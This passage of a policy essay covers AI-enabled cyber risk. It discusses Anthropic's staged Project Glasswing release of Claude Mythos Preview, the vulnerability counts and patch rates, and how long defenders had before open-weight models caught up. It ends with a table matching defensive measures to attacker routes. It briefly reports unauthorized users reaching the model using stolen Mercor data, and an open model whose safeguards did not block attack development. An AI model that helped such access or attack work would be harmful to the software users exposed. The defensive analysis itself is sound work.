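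The calculation suits frequent, limited harms, but it is a poor guide when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Few countries would accept a small yearly risk of an engineered pandemic just because the average harm looked tolerable.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. They worry most that societies will adapt too slowly, because societies took decades to act against smoking after the danger was widely understood. They therefore want companies to release their most advanced models in stages, so that defenders can complete at least some of the adaptation before everyone has access.

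### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a staged release in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. When it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April, the company said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Instead, it would let organisations responsible for important software use the model to find and repair flaws. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

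One of the first flaws Mythos Preview found was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. The faulty line was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run it five million times without catching the problem. This somewhat weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent, because defenders had used the older tools for years and still missed flaws that a new model could find.

Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. A few members of a private online forum then used it regularly, though not for hacking, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI, to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly still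 had access about two weeks later, when Anthropic said it was investigating.

As with the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, this case involved someone a company had trusted. But this group could use the model only on computers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled. Nobody has reported that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still end the group's access.

### What defenders did with the time

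Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than a thousand open-source projects.

| Open-source flaws by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Serious, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
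| Of these, checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went out unchecked because the maintainers had asked for them directly. Even so, the figures show that flaws had become much harder to fix than to find. The maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out the slowest ones.

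Companies repairing their own code did better. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that spare staff and authority over the code matter at least as much as access to the best model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since they would help attackers, and it expected many more patches within the usual 90 days. But it could have published the totals more often. Garrity (2026), who follows the project for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic did not update its public ledger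 of flaws from 22 May until around the start of September.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to join, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many were in industries that the original group had mostly missed, such as power, water and healthcare. The American ban on worldwide access to Mythos came later that month. Officials meant it to reduce cyber risk, but it also threatened to take away a tool that defenders were using. Anthropic then restored access to the model's successor, Mythos 5, for some American organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

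### How long the buffer lasted

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the first rival to come close. It was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so the buffer against attackers who wanted a private copy lasted until an open-weight model caught up. The possible dates for that differ by more than two months.

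| Open-weight release | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April | How it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | 16 June | 10 weeks | A trade-press claim that it matched Mythos at finding bugs |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | July | 12 to 16 weeks | Well behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws |
| GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | About 28 August | 20 weeks | Nearly as good as American models at hacking, in one report |

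The June date is probably too early. SecureWorld's *Alert* made the claim about GLM-5.2, but finding a flaw is only part of an attack. In broader tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before announcing Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3 did better but was still well behind the leading American models. The British and American institutes tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. CAISI reports that K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. K3 also helped to develop attacks, and its safeguards did nothing to prevent this.

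Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners and then released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This small staged release added about a tenth to the buffer.

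If GLM-5.3 had roughly the abilities that Mythos Preview had in April, the buffer lasted 143 days, or a little under five months. If it was weaker, the buffer was longer. The 143-day figure agrees with AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but it is rough, because the comparison in Axios was with American models in general and no published test cited here compares GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview.

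Some defenders also had more time than others. Many of the original partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so they may have had nearly six months. The organisations that joined on 2 June had 12 weeks at most, less any time spent meeting Anthropic's security requirements. A hospital or town council outside the project never had the model and depended on others for patches, which it then had to install.

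Five months is short compared with how long repairs usually take. Software companies normally allow 90 days before anyone publishes the details of a flaw. For flaws reported after 30 May, that period ended after GLM-5.3's weights were available. Open-source maintainers patched 75 serious flaws in the 45 days between the announcement and the May update. At that pace they would have patched about 240 by late August, less than half of the 530 already reported. They may well have sped up, but they would have had to work considerably faster to patch all 530 by then.

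On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. One open model arrived in under three months, so a defender who had planned around the forecast would have had less time than expected, although one model doesn't refute a forecast about many companies.

In late October, people began to talk about "Black October" after a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that the name marked the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize". He suspects that more people and money were going into repairs than ever, and takes reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

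A rise in disclosures may be partly good news, because defenders often find the flaws that are disclosed. The rise came about two months after GLM-5.3, but this timing does not show that the open model was responsible. Still, the disclosures suggest that much repair work remained when the buffer ended.

Mythos Preview probably improved safety less for the world at large than for the companies that had it. The world still benefits, because billions of people use those companies' software. Anthropic has continued to restrict later Mythos models, and on 6 October it announced that Glasswing members would move into a programme with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals. Each new model therefore starts another buffer period, and defenders who haven't finished fixing the last set of flaws will still have them to fix.

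### Matching measures to routes

In the cost formula, chip controls, weight security, account monitoring and release decisions all make it harder to obtain or use a model. Each is useful against actors whose easiest route it restricts, though they may switch to another. Resilience leaves every route open but adds to the work that remains after an attacker has a model, so the attacker can't avoid it by switching routes. It also takes the longest to put in place, which is the best reason for using the other measures to gain time. The durations below are rough and come mostly from experience with hacking.

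| Measure | What it makes dearer | For which actors | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Building a model, and running a stolen or downloaded one on a large scale | States and companies competing at the frontier; hardly at all for a group that needs 8 or 16 chips | Months at the frontier, and less for a fixed capability as it needs fewer chips |
| Weight security | Stealing a model | Criminals, activists and insiders; the most capable states only in part | Until an open model matches the stolen one, recently about four to seven months for hacking |
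| Account monitoring | Extracting a copy by querying, and misusing a hosted model | Rival developers, and criminals without a copy of their own | Sometimes only days for a single ban; overall, while hosted models remain better than open ones |
| Release decisions | Waiting for an open model | Everyone who would download one, above all small groups | Until another developer publishes an equal; Z.ai's own delay lasted two weeks |
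| Resilience | The remaining work, whichever route the actor takes | All attackers, though least where one success would be catastrophic | As long as people maintain it, after months or years of preparation |
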